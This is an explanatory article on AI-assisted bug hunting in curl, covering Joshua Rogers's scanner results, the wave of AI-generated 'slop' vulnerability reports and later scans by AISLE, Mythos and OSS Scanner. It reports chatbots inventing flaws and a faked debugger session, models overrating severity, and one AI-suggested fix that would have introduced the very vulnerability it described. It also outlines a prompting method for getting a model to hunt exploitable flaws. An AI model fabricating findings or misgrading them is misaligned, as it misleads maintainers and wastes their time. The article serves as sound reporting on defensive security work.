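# Joshua Rogers on AI-assisted bug hunting: the curl reports and the debate over what they mean for security

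## Who Joshua Rogers is, and why his reports to curl drew attention

Joshua Rogers is an Australian security researcher who, in September 2025, used commercial AI code scanners to find dozens of bugs in curl, a free program for transferring data over networks. These scanners use a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to look for flaws in source code without running it. Most of the bugs were small, and the story spread mainly because Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, praised the findings. Stenberg had complained in public for more than a year and a half about worthless AI-written vulnerability reports, and four months earlier he had begun banning the people who sent them. But he wrote on the social network Mastodon that Rogers had sent "a massive list of potential issues" and called them "truly awesome findings". He had already fixed 22 and had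 more than twice as many left to go through.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, thought the result especially notable given Stenberg's earlier complaints, which he set beside the new post. Rogers concluded more broadly that such scanners will eventually take over much of the code review that people do now. Whether curl's experience supports that depends on how much of the result came from the scanners rather than from Rogers. It also matters who has to do the work that follows once bugs become easy to find.

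### curl and the path of a vulnerability report

curl grew out of a small project called httpget, which started in late 1996. It is now both a command that people type and a library, libcurl, that programmers build into other software. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, put it at almost 180,000 lines of C, or about 50,000 words more than *War and Peace*. It handles 28 types of web address and has run on more than 100 operating systems. Stenberg estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, in phones, cars, game consoles and online services. One was aboard NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. Most people who depend on curl have never heard of it, and a serious flaw in it could expose a great many of them at once.

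A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to cause harm. Curl's maintainers, who look after the project and decide what changes go in, call any other bug "just a bug" and fix it as usual. Someone who finds a suspected vulnerability reports it confidentially, usually through HackerOne, a commercial platform for such reports. A member of curl's security team acknowledges the report, reads the code in question and asks the reporter to explain anything unclear. Through this process, called triage, the team decides whether the suspected flaw is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. If the suspicion is wrong, the report is a false positive.

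If a report turns out to be right, the team grades the flaw's severity and gives it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The details stay under embargo, or secret, until a fix is ready, so that attackers do not get a head start. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg announced that 22 vulnerabilities under embargo were awaiting the release of October 14, 2026, and that one was serious enough for the project to bring the date forward.

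For about seven years curl also ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. It paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

curl's maintainers also search for bugs themselves, using tools that Stenberg describes as having improved in stages. In the early 2000s, compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, got better at warning about mistakes. Then came traditional static analysers, which check source code against fixed rules without running it. In the mid-2010s curl added fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a running program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. The project runs several of these tools continuously and fixes everything they flag, so Stenberg was surprised when Rogers brought more than two hundred further findings, meaning suspected flaws that a scanner has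 listed but nobody has checked.

### Slop reports, 2023 to 2026

Even before chatbots, curl's bounty attracted people whom Stenberg calls "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in whatever they found. He could dismiss their bad reports about as fast as crude spam. In January 2024 he wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that AI had begun to make bad reports look good, so they took longer to reject. The bounty had by then brought in 415 reports, of which 64 described confirmed vulnerabilities, 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar, and the other 66% described neither.

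Stenberg gave two examples. In the fall of 2023, the day before curl was due to publish a high-severity vulnerability, a user claimed that the details had already leaked. The user mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg soon saw that the claim mixed up facts from older issues. The second case took more of his time. On the morning of December 28, 2023, somebody with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory it has reserved) in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was tidy and detailed, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the overflow, which did not exist. He asked where it was, received several confused answers, and closed the case that afternoon. He could not prove that a language model had written the replies, though they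 had several signs of it.

People now use the term "slop report" for a plausible but wrong vulnerability report that someone generated with AI and sent without competent checking. Such reports take much less effort to produce than to check. Anyone can ask a chatbot to find a security hole in curl and make it sound terrible, then send the answer within minutes. Someone on the project then has to investigate, and because security comes before nearly everything else, that person stops fixing real bugs. Before chatbots, writing a convincing report took enough work to keep most people from trying.

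In May 2025, Stenberg announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that every reporter would have to declare any use of AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone whose report the team judged to be slop. He compared the volume of reports to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic until it stops working, and said the project had yet to see one valid security report made with AI help. For example, a report from that month described a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, and included output from a debugger. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake.

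None of the countermeasures worked for long. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Joe Brockmeier, 2026) covers the talk Stenberg gave about them at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. Reporters disclosed their use of AI three or four times, then stopped disclosing it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, and that the rate had dropped to one in 20 or 30. His January 2024 count of 64 out of 415, a little under one in six, supports the older rate. The newer rate is a rough estimate from the talk, and it covers all reports, including those that people wrote without AI.

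Stenberg blamed the hope of a payout. Nearly every report was submitted as critical, the grade that paid $10,000. Actual payments were far smaller. AISLE, a security company, counted a little over $90,000 for 81 discoveries, an average of about $1,100 each. At the end of January 2026 the project announced the end of the bounty, and from February it paid nothing for reports. Stenberg's first impression, on February 4, was that removing the money "may not make much difference". The project also moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. Stenberg soon called that move a mistake, and on March 1 reports went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

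Rogers's list therefore arrived in the middle of the slop period, and the slop continued after it. Curl had received its first accurate AI-assisted report on August 11, 2025, from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for vulnerabilities. That report led to a CVE. Stenberg also had to change his mind about AI less than the headlines implied. In the complaint of January 2024, he had already predicted that such tools would do much better with "an ever so tiny (intelligent) human check", though he had no large example of this until September 2025.

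### Rogers's career and commercial interests

Rogers comes from Melbourne and lives in Kraków. In *About Me*, he traces his start to 2007, when he was exploiting glitches in the online game RuneScape. He later ran a forum about such glitches and had to defend its servers against people like its users. He took a degree in applied mathematics, worked as a bartender in Poland, and in late 2020 joined the security team at the browser maker Opera Software. He managed the company's bug bounty, so he had experience receiving reports as well as sending them. He left in early 2024, and from January 2025 he worked full-time at a cryptocurrency firm. *AI slop?*, an article in the Swedish electronics journal Elektroniktidningen that interviewed him, credits him with 15 years in security.

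Rogers signed up for free trials of the scanners because his employer reviews a lot of code and wanted something to lighten the load. He published the results in September 2025 in a review titled *Hacking with AI SASTs* ("SAST" stands for static application security testing). In it, he states that nobody had paid him and that the vendors did not know he would write about them. In the same paragraph, he says he would accept cash or shares from any such company that wanted him to find open-source vulnerabilities with its product and advertise the fact.

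He was also alert to publicity. He told Josh Bressers, host of the podcast *Open Source Security*, that scanning curl had come naturally because everyone uses it. A few weeks later, in *Retrospective*, Rogers called it a "calculated decision", made partly because curl was famous for denouncing AI slop. The two explanations are compatible, but the second shows that he understood how valuable praise from Stenberg would be.

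Rogers later went to work for a company of this kind, AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Its co-founder Stanislav Fort had been sending curl his own AI-assisted findings in the same weeks as Rogers. In October 2025 Rogers wrote that he had not tested AISLE's product, which had just come out. AISLE's *Newsroom* lists two posts under his name, dated May 7, 2026, about flaws in the operating system FreeBSD, so he must have joined in the seven months between. The next month AISLE (2026) announced that it had found six of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's June release, and named Rogers, "of the AISLE Research Team", as the reporter of all six.

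In November 2026 the AI company Cohere bought AISLE. Cohere announced new posts for Fort and the two other founders, but it is unclear whether Rogers stayed on. His biography, which he notes is out of date, still lists him as on the sabbatical he began in 2024.

The ranking Rogers published in 2025 did not benefit his future employer, AISLE. It put a rival product, ZeroPath, first and credited it with about 98% of the curl bugs. There is more reason for caution about his general enthusiasm for AI scanners, because he had told the industry that he was open to offers. The curl results are the safest part of his case because they do not rest on his word. Stenberg and his colleagues, who had no commercial tie to Rogers, checked the findings and decided which ones deserved a fix. AISLE says that curl's maintainers have used its system since early February 2026, some months after Stenberg's praise.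 Anything Rogers wrote for AISLE from May 2026 on is the work of a vendor's employee.

### The first reports

Rogers nearly did not write to curl because he was afraid of ending up on Stenberg's public list of slop reports. He told Elektroniktidningen that he could see the bugs in the code but still worried about a "0.001% chance" of being wrong and landing in the "hall of shame".

The first report in the exchange, in mid-September 2025, concerned an obscure curl feature that transfers files over FTP, an old protocol, with the user logging in through Kerberos, a system for proving identity on a network. ZeroPath had flagged a memory error in that code. Rogers's two accounts of the error differ slightly. In September he described code that reads beyond the end of its data, and in October a buffer overflow, which is usually worse. The report was accurate either way. While he and the maintainers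 were working out what to do, they discovered a second bug, an endless loop in code that every such transfer runs. Nobody had complained, although the feature had not worked since 2024.

The first bug, a memory error, was not classified as a vulnerability and received no CVE, because the second bug, in a loop, kept attackers from reaching the faulty code. Stenberg attributed this to "sheer luck". Fixing only the loop would have made the memory error reachable, and the feature had no users, so the maintainers removed Kerberos support for FTP altogether. Rogers was pleased, since he regards unmaintained code as a security problem in itself.

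More reports followed. At this stage Rogers read each finding himself and tried to establish whether it was real before writing to the project. By the time he had sent about 15, Stenberg had noticed that they concerned unrelated parts of curl, some of which Stenberg had not touched in years. A person reviewing code by hand does not usually jump around like that, so Stenberg emailed to ask where the findings were coming from, and Rogers told him about the scanners.

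Stenberg asked Rogers to send everything, unreviewed. He would do the triage himself, since he knew the code far better than Rogers did. Four months earlier he had promised to ban people for sending him unchecked AI output, but he had some grounds for an exception. Rogers had already sent him a run of reports that held up, and had been open about their source when asked. The new material was also labelled as raw scanner output, not presented as confirmed emergencies. Rogers sent the full list, and Stenberg and his fellow maintainer Stefan Eissing got through it within a couple of days, merging about 50 fixes. They believed this was all of it, but Rogers then sent a second list and a third.

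## Rogers's case: what the scanners found and what his judgement added

Rogers considers AI code scanners probably the most influential new way of finding vulnerabilities since about 2013, when a free program called afl-fuzz made fuzzing popular again. In his September 2025 review, he described tools that found real flaws in complicated code within minutes, and different ones on the next run. He thought the scanners were most valuable for exposing places where the code does something other than what its author evidently intended.

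Traditional static analysers mostly cannot do this. In his October follow-up, Rogers compared them to spell-checkers, which look for mistakes on a fixed list, and compared AI code scanners to grammar checkers, which use context to decide whether something is a mistake. A line of code can be valid and still do the opposite of what the comment above it describes, just as a sentence can be wrong even though every word is spelled correctly. Rogers saw some irony here, because language models also work by matching patterns. However, they match against something close to the whole internet, while a traditional analyser has only its rules.

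Rogers was critical of some uses of AI. The index of his blog, *LLM Feed for Hacker Joshua Rogers' blog* (2026), lists a March 2025 post titled "LLMs are destroying art" and three later posts about AI slop in other people's software.

Stenberg was less enthusiastic. He placed the new scanners one step above fuzzing in the history of curl's tools, which fits Rogers's comparison with 2013, but he called them "more evolution than revolution" because curl fixes several hundred bugs in a normal release anyway.

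### How the scanners work

The vendors publish little about how their products work, and Rogers warned that parts of his description might be wrong. He based it on a ZeroPath blog post, what the scans displayed and what vendors told him. He assumed that the other products work roughly like ZeroPath.

A scanner first takes in the source code and indexes it. Rogers could only guess at how this works, but he thought the scanner probably converts pieces of code into lists of numbers, which it uses to find the pieces most relevant to what the model is examining. It probably also builds a syntax tree, a map of the code's structure that the model can query. Some products also try to establish what the program is for, which helps to prevent silly findings. For example, one scanner reported that outsiders could make Squid connect to other websites, which is what Squid, a web proxy, is designed to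 do.

The scanner then has to select which code to examine. Rogers considered this the hardest part of building one, because nobody can simply hand a model a few hundred thousand lines and ask for the vulnerabilities. He knew that some products first run traditional static analysers with very loose rules, which flag far too much but give the model places to start. Some products also search for points where outside data enters the program, and for operations where such data has often caused trouble. ZeroPath's output indicated that it also queries the model about one function or file at a time. Rogers did not know whether its competitors do this, but he thought they should.

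When the model finds a suspicious piece of code, it reads the other functions involved, where a hurried reviewer might guess what they do from their names, and follows data from one variable to the next. The scanner then filters and ranks the results. It tries to drop findings that the model invented, and those where the faulty code can never run or a check elsewhere prevents harm. It should also merge duplicates.

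Rogers found this last stage inconsistent. ZeroPath often listed the same flaw more than once. It also misread macros, the shorthand that C programmers define for the compiler to expand, which produced many false positives. The severity labels were of little use. ZeroPath gave a low rating to flaws he considered critical, and a critical rating to a read just one byte past the end of a buffer.

Stenberg pointed out that the new scanners read source files directly, so they cover all of curl's code. Traditional analysers generally need a working build of the program, and people can build curl in countless combinations for different systems and with different libraries, too many for any project to analyse them all. Stenberg thought the scanners' wider coverage was a primary reason for the large number of findings, since analysers had barely examined much of the code before. The number of findings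 is therefore weaker evidence of clever analysis than it seems, because an older tool might have caught some of the same bugs if it could have reached them.

### Rogers's routine

Because results vary from run to run, Rogers scans the whole codebase twice, then adds a rule in plain English and scans it a third time. In his most successful rule, he told the scanner to look for serious bugs of every kind, whether or not they were vulnerabilities, and to work out what the programmer had intended and report any place where the code did something different. ZeroPath shows which findings come from a rule, and many of the critical findings came from this one.

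The rule was probably Rogers's most important contribution to the later curl results. Vendors sell these products for finding vulnerabilities, but curl had few left that were easy to find. Most of the problems the maintainers fixed were ordinary bugs, and a user who asked only about security might have missed many of them.

The findings still needed triage. Rogers told Bressers that with unfamiliar projects he sometimes understood every word of a finding but not the whole. He then looked at the scanner's suggested fix, since the changed lines often made the problem clear. He also gave ChatGPT the description and the source code and asked whether the bug was real. If it needed more code, he had it list the searches he should run. For some bugs it wrote a short program that demonstrated the fault. Rogers wrote that this cut his triage time drastically, but he did not report how often ChatGPT's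 answers were wrong.

Rogers never forwarded a suggested patch unchanged. All of them needed at least some reworking to fit the project's style, and many addressed the immediate symptom but not the underlying cause. When he could not tell whether an attacker could exploit a bug, he reported it as an ordinary bug and told the maintainers he was unsure.

At curl, however, Rogers did this triage only for the first 15 or so reports. The later totals therefore show what ZeroPath could do when he had set it up and curl's maintainers checked the raw output. They depended little on his skill at sorting true findings from false ones.

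### The product test

Before testing the scanners on real projects, Rogers compared them on code with known flaws. The samples covered 14 classes of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. He also tried some of the scanners on malicious JavaScript packages.

| Scanner | Deliberately vulnerable code | Malicious code | Real open-source projects |
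|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | Found practically 100% | Found some, though Rogers did not test for it | Found hundreds of bugs |
| Almanax | Found 85% | Found about 15% | Found very few bugs |
| Corgea | Found 80% | Found about 30% | Found major flaws |
| Gecko and Amplify | Found almost none | Found none | Found almost none |

Rogers still placed Corgea second overall, ahead of Almanax. About half of Corgea's findings were false positives, but it could trace flaws across several files. Almanax struggled with that, and it missed a basic SQL injection in a ten-line sample. Rogers minded false positives less than missed bugs because the false positives often pointed to fragile code. In one case, Corgea wrongly reported an SQL injection in Opera's code, but the line contained a pointless function call worth removing.

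The test is a reasonable guide to which products were worth trying in 2025, but not much more. It is one person's account, and Rogers gave percentages without sample sizes. He also did not report how many times he ran each scanner, which matters because the output changes with each run. His comments on Almanax are somewhat inconsistent, since he praised it for finding malicious code even though it caught only about 15% of his malicious samples.

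Rogers also saw that it is hard to measure what a scanner misses. If he tested it on an old bug with a public CVE, the scanner might simply recognise the bug. So he used an unfixed bug that he had found by hand. It was in image-size, a JavaScript package that reads the dimensions of a picture and has 14.5 million downloads a week. Some image files consist of blocks, each labelled with its own size, and the package moves through the file by adding each block's size to its current position. If a file gives a block's size as zero, the position never changes and the program loops forever.

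Every scanner missed the infinite loop, and they still missed it after Rogers wrote a detailed rule about such bugs, with examples. One failure can't show how often the scanners miss bugs like this, but this one takes only a few lines to explain, and a person had already found it without them.

### The results in curl

The curl maintainers judged the findings in Rogers's three lists, which contained over 200, 47 and 158 findings, more than 400 in all. The first 50 or so fixes all came from the first list. By October 19, 2025, Rogers counted about 150 fixes for bugs that ZeroPath had detected, and he expected roughly 200 by the end of the following week. At 150 fixes, a little over a third of the findings had led to a change, and the maintainers were still working through the rest.

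Stenberg's figures imply that about 25% of the findings on the first list led to fixes, while Rogers reported, citing Stenberg, that only about 20% of ZeroPath's findings were false positives. The rest were neither false nor worth a fix. Stenberg described many of these as too minor to bother with, and the maintainers did not quite agree with others. Somebody had to read all 200 findings on the first list. If the 20% rate held for that list, about 40 were false, 50 led to fixes and 110 fell in between. Both percentages are rough, but they suggest that ZeroPath's findings were correct far more often than they led to fixes.

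None of the bugs was critical. Rogers told Bressers that they were mostly edge cases in old code, with slight security implications at most. The fixes went into curl 8.17.0, released in November 2025. Stenberg, in *curl 8.17.0*, counted 448 bug fixes in that release, only one of which fixed a vulnerability. ZeroPath's findings may have accounted for a third or more of the fixes, but they can have led to at most one CVE in that release.

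Rogers reported more serious results elsewhere. He wrote that the scans found hundreds of real bugs in about 20 well-known open-source projects, including more than 200 in Squid. The worst he described were in sudo, a program that lets Unix users run commands as an administrator. They were in a little-known feature that sends logs to another machine, and sudo's developers have since patched them. One was in how sudo checked the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. The program accepted a certificate with the wrong name if that name led to the same network address as the right one.

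### Two bugs in detail

One of the curl bugs is a good example of what Rogers meant by a mismatch. curl logs in to mail servers through SASL, a framework that lets the two sides agree on a login method. curl records the methods the server offers as a row of bits, one per method, where 1 means the method is on the list and 0 means it is not. If a login fails because curl cannot decode the server's message, curl should remove that method from the list and try another. A comment in the code described this step as "Remove the offending mechanism from the supported list".

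The line below the comment used XOR, an operation that flips a bit. Flipping a 1 to 0 removes the method, as intended. But if the method was not on the list, flipping its 0 to 1 adds it. The correct operation is AND NOT, which sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. The table shows both cases with four methods, although curl's real list has 11.

| | Method on the list | Method not on the list |
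|---|---|---|
| List before | 0111 | 0101 |
| Method to remove | 0010 | 0010 |
| List after XOR | 0101 | 0111 |
| List after AND NOT | 0101 | 0101 |

The line was nearly 12 years old. Holme's *imap/pop3/smtp* (2013) added it in December 2013 as part of a change that let curl fall back to a simpler login method. It lasted partly because it usually worked. In the older source file, Stenberg's *curl_sasl.c*, curl picks its login method from those on the list, so the bit is normally 1 when the faulty line runs, and XOR gives the right answer. The bug was mostly a risk for anyone who later changed the surrounding code. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to catch it, and there would be no reason for a fixed rule to flag XOR, which programmers often use legitimately. The comment revealed the mistake. Stenberg's *RELEASE curl 8.17.0* (2025), the official list of changes, includes the repair, and curl's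 corrected source uses AND NOT.

Stenberg noted that relying on comments can also cause a scanner to report false findings when a comment is outdated. In another case, the code was fine but a comment wrongly described one of a function's inputs as optional. Leaving it out would have crashed the program. The maintainers corrected the comment.

The second bug had clearer security consequences. When curl sends mail, it first connects to the server without encryption and requests a list of the server's features. A server that can encrypt the connection includes the keyword STARTTLS in its reply. The standard for SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, requires programs to accept such keywords in upper or lower case, but curl recognised only capitals. If a server replied with "starttls", curl treated encryption as unavailable and could send the mail unencrypted. Rogers reported the same mistake in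 curl's code for IMAP, the protocol for reading mail, and the release notes list a similar fix for POP3, another mail protocol.

A reviewer has to know what the standard requires to find the STARTTLS bug. Rogers doubted that anyone doing a general review would read the standard for every protocol curl supports. As far as he could tell, the scanners had no internet access, so the model had presumably learned the rules in training. Another finding of this kind concerned TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol. curl did not check that every part of a file came from the server that had started the transfer, so another machine on the network could have inserted its own data.

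### Rogers's forecast and his 2026 findings

In 2025 Rogers saw the scanners as an aid to human reviewers of critical code, such as the code he worked on at the cryptocurrency firm. He expected the scanners to replace those reviewers in the long term, for business as well as technical reasons, and thought they could already replace reviewers of less important code. He took no pleasure in predicting that penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, would lose much of their work and that many would lose their jobs. He thought the talented ones would carry on, because the hardest part of hacking is knowing what to attack and what a successful attack makes possible.

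For now, he advised security teams to keep a person involved and not to apply automatic fixes directly. He worried that developers would otherwise lose touch with their own code.

His tests compared scanners with one another and never with a human reviewer on the same code, so they do not show whether the forecast is right. The few direct comparisons he mentions had mixed results. He found the image-size loop by hand, and every scanner missed it. But a scanner found a flaw in some of Opera's open-source code that let an attacker run commands remotely. Rogers and the rest of Opera's security team had looked at that code and missed the flaw.

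His work at AISLE the following year produced more serious vulnerabilities. AISLE's blog published a post under his name on March 3, 2026, so he was working with the company by then. On April 29, FreeBSD (2026) credited him with finding a flaw in dhclient, the program its operating system uses to obtain a network address. The flaw let an attacker run commands on the machine from elsewhere on the network, and it affected every supported version. In a second advisory that day, FreeBSD credited him with finding a memory error in the same program that an attacker could also trigger remotely.

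The six curl vulnerabilities Rogers reported for AISLE in 2026 were a mix of memory errors and mistakes about identity. In one, curl could pick another user's password for the same server. In the oldest, which dated from March 2001, libcurl could reuse an open connection even after the program had switched to a different client certificate, the file that proves to a server who is connecting. A request could therefore go out under the wrong identity.

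Curl's advisory, *CVE-2026-8932* (2026), rates that last flaw as low severity, while the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026), shows a score of 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The maintainers' rating is probably the better guide to the practical risk, since the flaw only affects programs that change certificate settings partway through a libcurl session and then keep using it.

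By AISLE's account, its software had also taken over some of the work that Rogers did by hand in 2025. The company wrote that its system generated the fixes for three of the six curl vulnerabilities. It also wrote that an AI system flagged the code containing the first FreeBSD flaw, present since 2005, and that AI agents did the initial triage. Rogers then traced the relevant code paths himself.

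## Whether AI bug hunting still needs a skilled person, and what a real bug costs

In 2025 Rogers and Stenberg both thought that AI code scanners needed a capable user. Stenberg praised what a good tool could do "in the hands of a competent person", a line that Rogers quoted. Rogers told Bressers that someone who just pasted findings into bug reports would have been right perhaps half the time, depending on the product and on luck. Even a very large codebase produced no more than about 250 findings, few enough for Rogers to go through them all himself. Stenberg called the tools "more evolution than revolution", but added that he might be speaking too early.

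By mid-2026, others were arguing that the user mattered much less. Some credited the language models, and some credited the software that companies build around them.

### The model or the software around it

Thomas Ptacek worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In March 2026 he argued in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that people would soon do much of the important work in his old field, maybe most of it, by pointing an AI agent at source code and asking it for unknown flaws. An agent is a model that can run programs and work through many steps unaided. He noted that researchers look for known kinds of mistake, then work out whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty code. A model has already learned those kinds of mistake from its training data, along with a great deal about how large programs fit together. Because an attack either works or fails, an agent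 can also test its own guesses, and it can keep searching for as long as it is run. Ptacek estimated that researchers had been spending 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on slow work that he compared to jigsaw puzzles, and he argued that a model can now do that work for anyone.

His main example is Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whose team had used the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to find 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini uses a short script to go through a project one source file at a time. For each file, he tells the model that he is in a hacking contest and asks it to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from that file. He then gives each report back to the model and asks it to check that the flaw is real. Ptacek put the success rate at almost 100% and thought anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes.

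Rogers had ruled out simply asking a model for the vulnerabilities in a large program, and Carlini comes close to doing that. But Carlini's script tells the model where to start looking, which solves the problem Rogers had in mind. ZeroPath seems to work in much the same way, so the disagreement is mainly over how much anyone needs to build around the model. Ptacek expects very little will be needed. He cites Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that more data and computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Some of the researchers he consulted were less sure. One thought people with good program-analysis tools would still have the advantage. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been written down, so a model may not be able to reproduce them.

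Companies that sell scanners are the main supporters of the view that the software around the model, often called the harness, matters most. Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, argued this for ZeroPath. AISLE calls AI security primarily an engineering problem and holds that smaller models in a good system can beat larger ones. PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, wrote that the useful work happens around the model, in tests, validation and human review. All three have a commercial reason to think so, because fewer customers would need them if a rented model and a 15-minute script were enough. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models, have the opposite interest.

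Walker did have some evidence from a test in which ZeroPath showed Opus 4.6 single functions containing known vulnerabilities and asked whether anything was wrong. The model found about 28.5% of the vulnerabilities, reported a great many false positives, and gave different answers on each run. Walker's figure is the share of known flaws that the model found, while Carlini's near-perfect score appears to be the share of reported flaws that were real. If so, the two results are compatible, because a method can miss most flaws even when nearly all the ones it reports are real.

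### Reports to curl after the slop

Slop reports had almost disappeared from curl by spring 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the confirmed rate (the share of reports that curl accepts as vulnerabilities) at 15 or 16%, about the same as before the slop. Reporters were still using AI. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent.

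Stenberg mostly credits better tools, since the AIs had largely stopped making things up. The end of the bounty may also have driven away some of the worst reporters. But in what he called an unscientific poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain.

Reports also improved more than the confirmed rate shows. In Stenberg's January 2024 count, 19% of reports described ordinary bugs or something similar, compared with about 43% in 2026. The share that identified any real problem therefore rose from about a third to nearly 60%. The reporters and their tools had become much better at finding mistakes in curl, but their claims to have found a vulnerability were correct only about as often as before.

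Finding security problems also took less skill. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that "anyone with time and some experimental spirits" could now find them. Even writing a program that triggers the flaw, once among the hardest parts of a report, now took only a prompt or two.

### Mythos and the vendors' comparisons

That remark came in response to a scan by Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered it so good at finding security flaws that it let only selected companies use it at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone with access scanned curl for him instead, and he received the results on May 6.

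The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing, but he considered AI code scanners in general far better than any traditional analyser.

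Walker published his article on the day Stenberg's post appeared. He compared the single vulnerability Mythos found with the nearly 170 issues that curl had fixed thanks to Rogers, and concluded that the harness matters more than the model. The comparison is weak, mainly because Mythos scanned a much cleaner program. In the previous eight to ten months, curl's maintainers had merged 200 to 300 fixes for problems found by AI tools, chiefly ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security. The first scanner run on a codebase finds the easy bugs. Walker also counted only vulnerabilities for Mythos but all issues for ZeroPath. Nearly all of ZeroPath's issues were ordinary bugs, so the comparable figure for Mythos is about 20. A fair test would run both products on the same version of curl and count their findings the same way.

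AISLE came closer to a fair test in August, because it scanned curl last, after Stenberg had published its rivals' results. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes how Stenberg posted on August 24 that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then sent 29 reports. The security team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, in time for the next release on September 2.

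It is decent evidence that one system can find flaws that others miss, but it does not show how much of the result came from AISLE's software and how much from its staff. Stenberg credits both the company's tools and the "team of skilled humans" behind them, who had been working on curl for about a year. It is also unclear how much time and computing power went into each scan.

AISLE scored the contest six to zero, but less than two weeks later, on September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic, a model maker, reported a much more serious flaw. It was found with OSS Scanner, the company's scanning service for important open-source projects, and it made curl bring its October release forward. Stenberg called it one of the worst in curl for a long time and graded it high. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two others of that grade since 2021.

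The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A malicious server could break off an HTTP/2 upload in a way that left curl holding the address of a discarded record. The server could then put its own data into that memory and run code on the user's machine. An attacker would need an upload of about 135 kilobytes, a particular arrangement of memory and an attack that fitted into about 23 bytes, so the most likely result was a crash. The flaw still mattered more than AISLE's six low-severity findings combined, although a tally of CVEs would count it as only one.

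### Finding flaws and judging them

Curl's maintainers enrolled in OSS Scanner at the end of October. On November 5 they received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, and it listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs.

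The remaining finding was completely wrong. Its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability it described. A user who applied the fix without understanding it would have made curl less safe.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The 11% is not directly comparable with the spring's 15 or 16%, because curl had since become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

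The maintainers tightened the rule because of the kind of flaw people kept reporting. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models combine options in "crazy" sequences that no real program is likely to use. Other faults would appear every time, so any programmer who wrote code that triggered them would notice at once. To dismiss these findings, a person has to know how people use curl, and the source code contains little of that information. The decision also depends partly on policy, so a flaw that curl would have accepted as a vulnerability in April might be just a bug in November, although the code had not changed.

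Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, came to a similar view through its own work finding bugs. In June 2026 it started a project with OpenAI in which its engineers use OpenAI's models to search open-source software for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week, and 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which maintainers had already merged. The model GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete set-up for fuzzing a well-known C library in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimated would have taken one of its own experts two to three weeks.

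Trail of Bits concluded that "finding the bugs is now the easy part". The hard part is confirming them, grading their severity and writing a fix that the maintainer will accept. Without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. They did much better when a project had written down which attacks it worries about and how it grades severity, so at least some of this judgement can be passed on to a model. Trail of Bits sells expert judgement, so it would naturally emphasise its importance. But Stenberg, who has to read the reports, also says that AI is bad at grading flaws, though he adds that human reporters are too.

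Curl took part in the project, and one engineer spent a week on its code. In the June 12, 2026 edition of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg reported that this work produced 22 issues and that curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

Rogers and Stenberg were therefore right that somebody competent has to be involved, but that person no longer has to be the one running the scanner. If a reporter can't tell whether a flaw matters, the maintainer has to work it out. Stenberg agreed to do this when he asked Rogers for his raw results. By 2026, much of curl's security work happened this way, whether or not he had asked for the reports.

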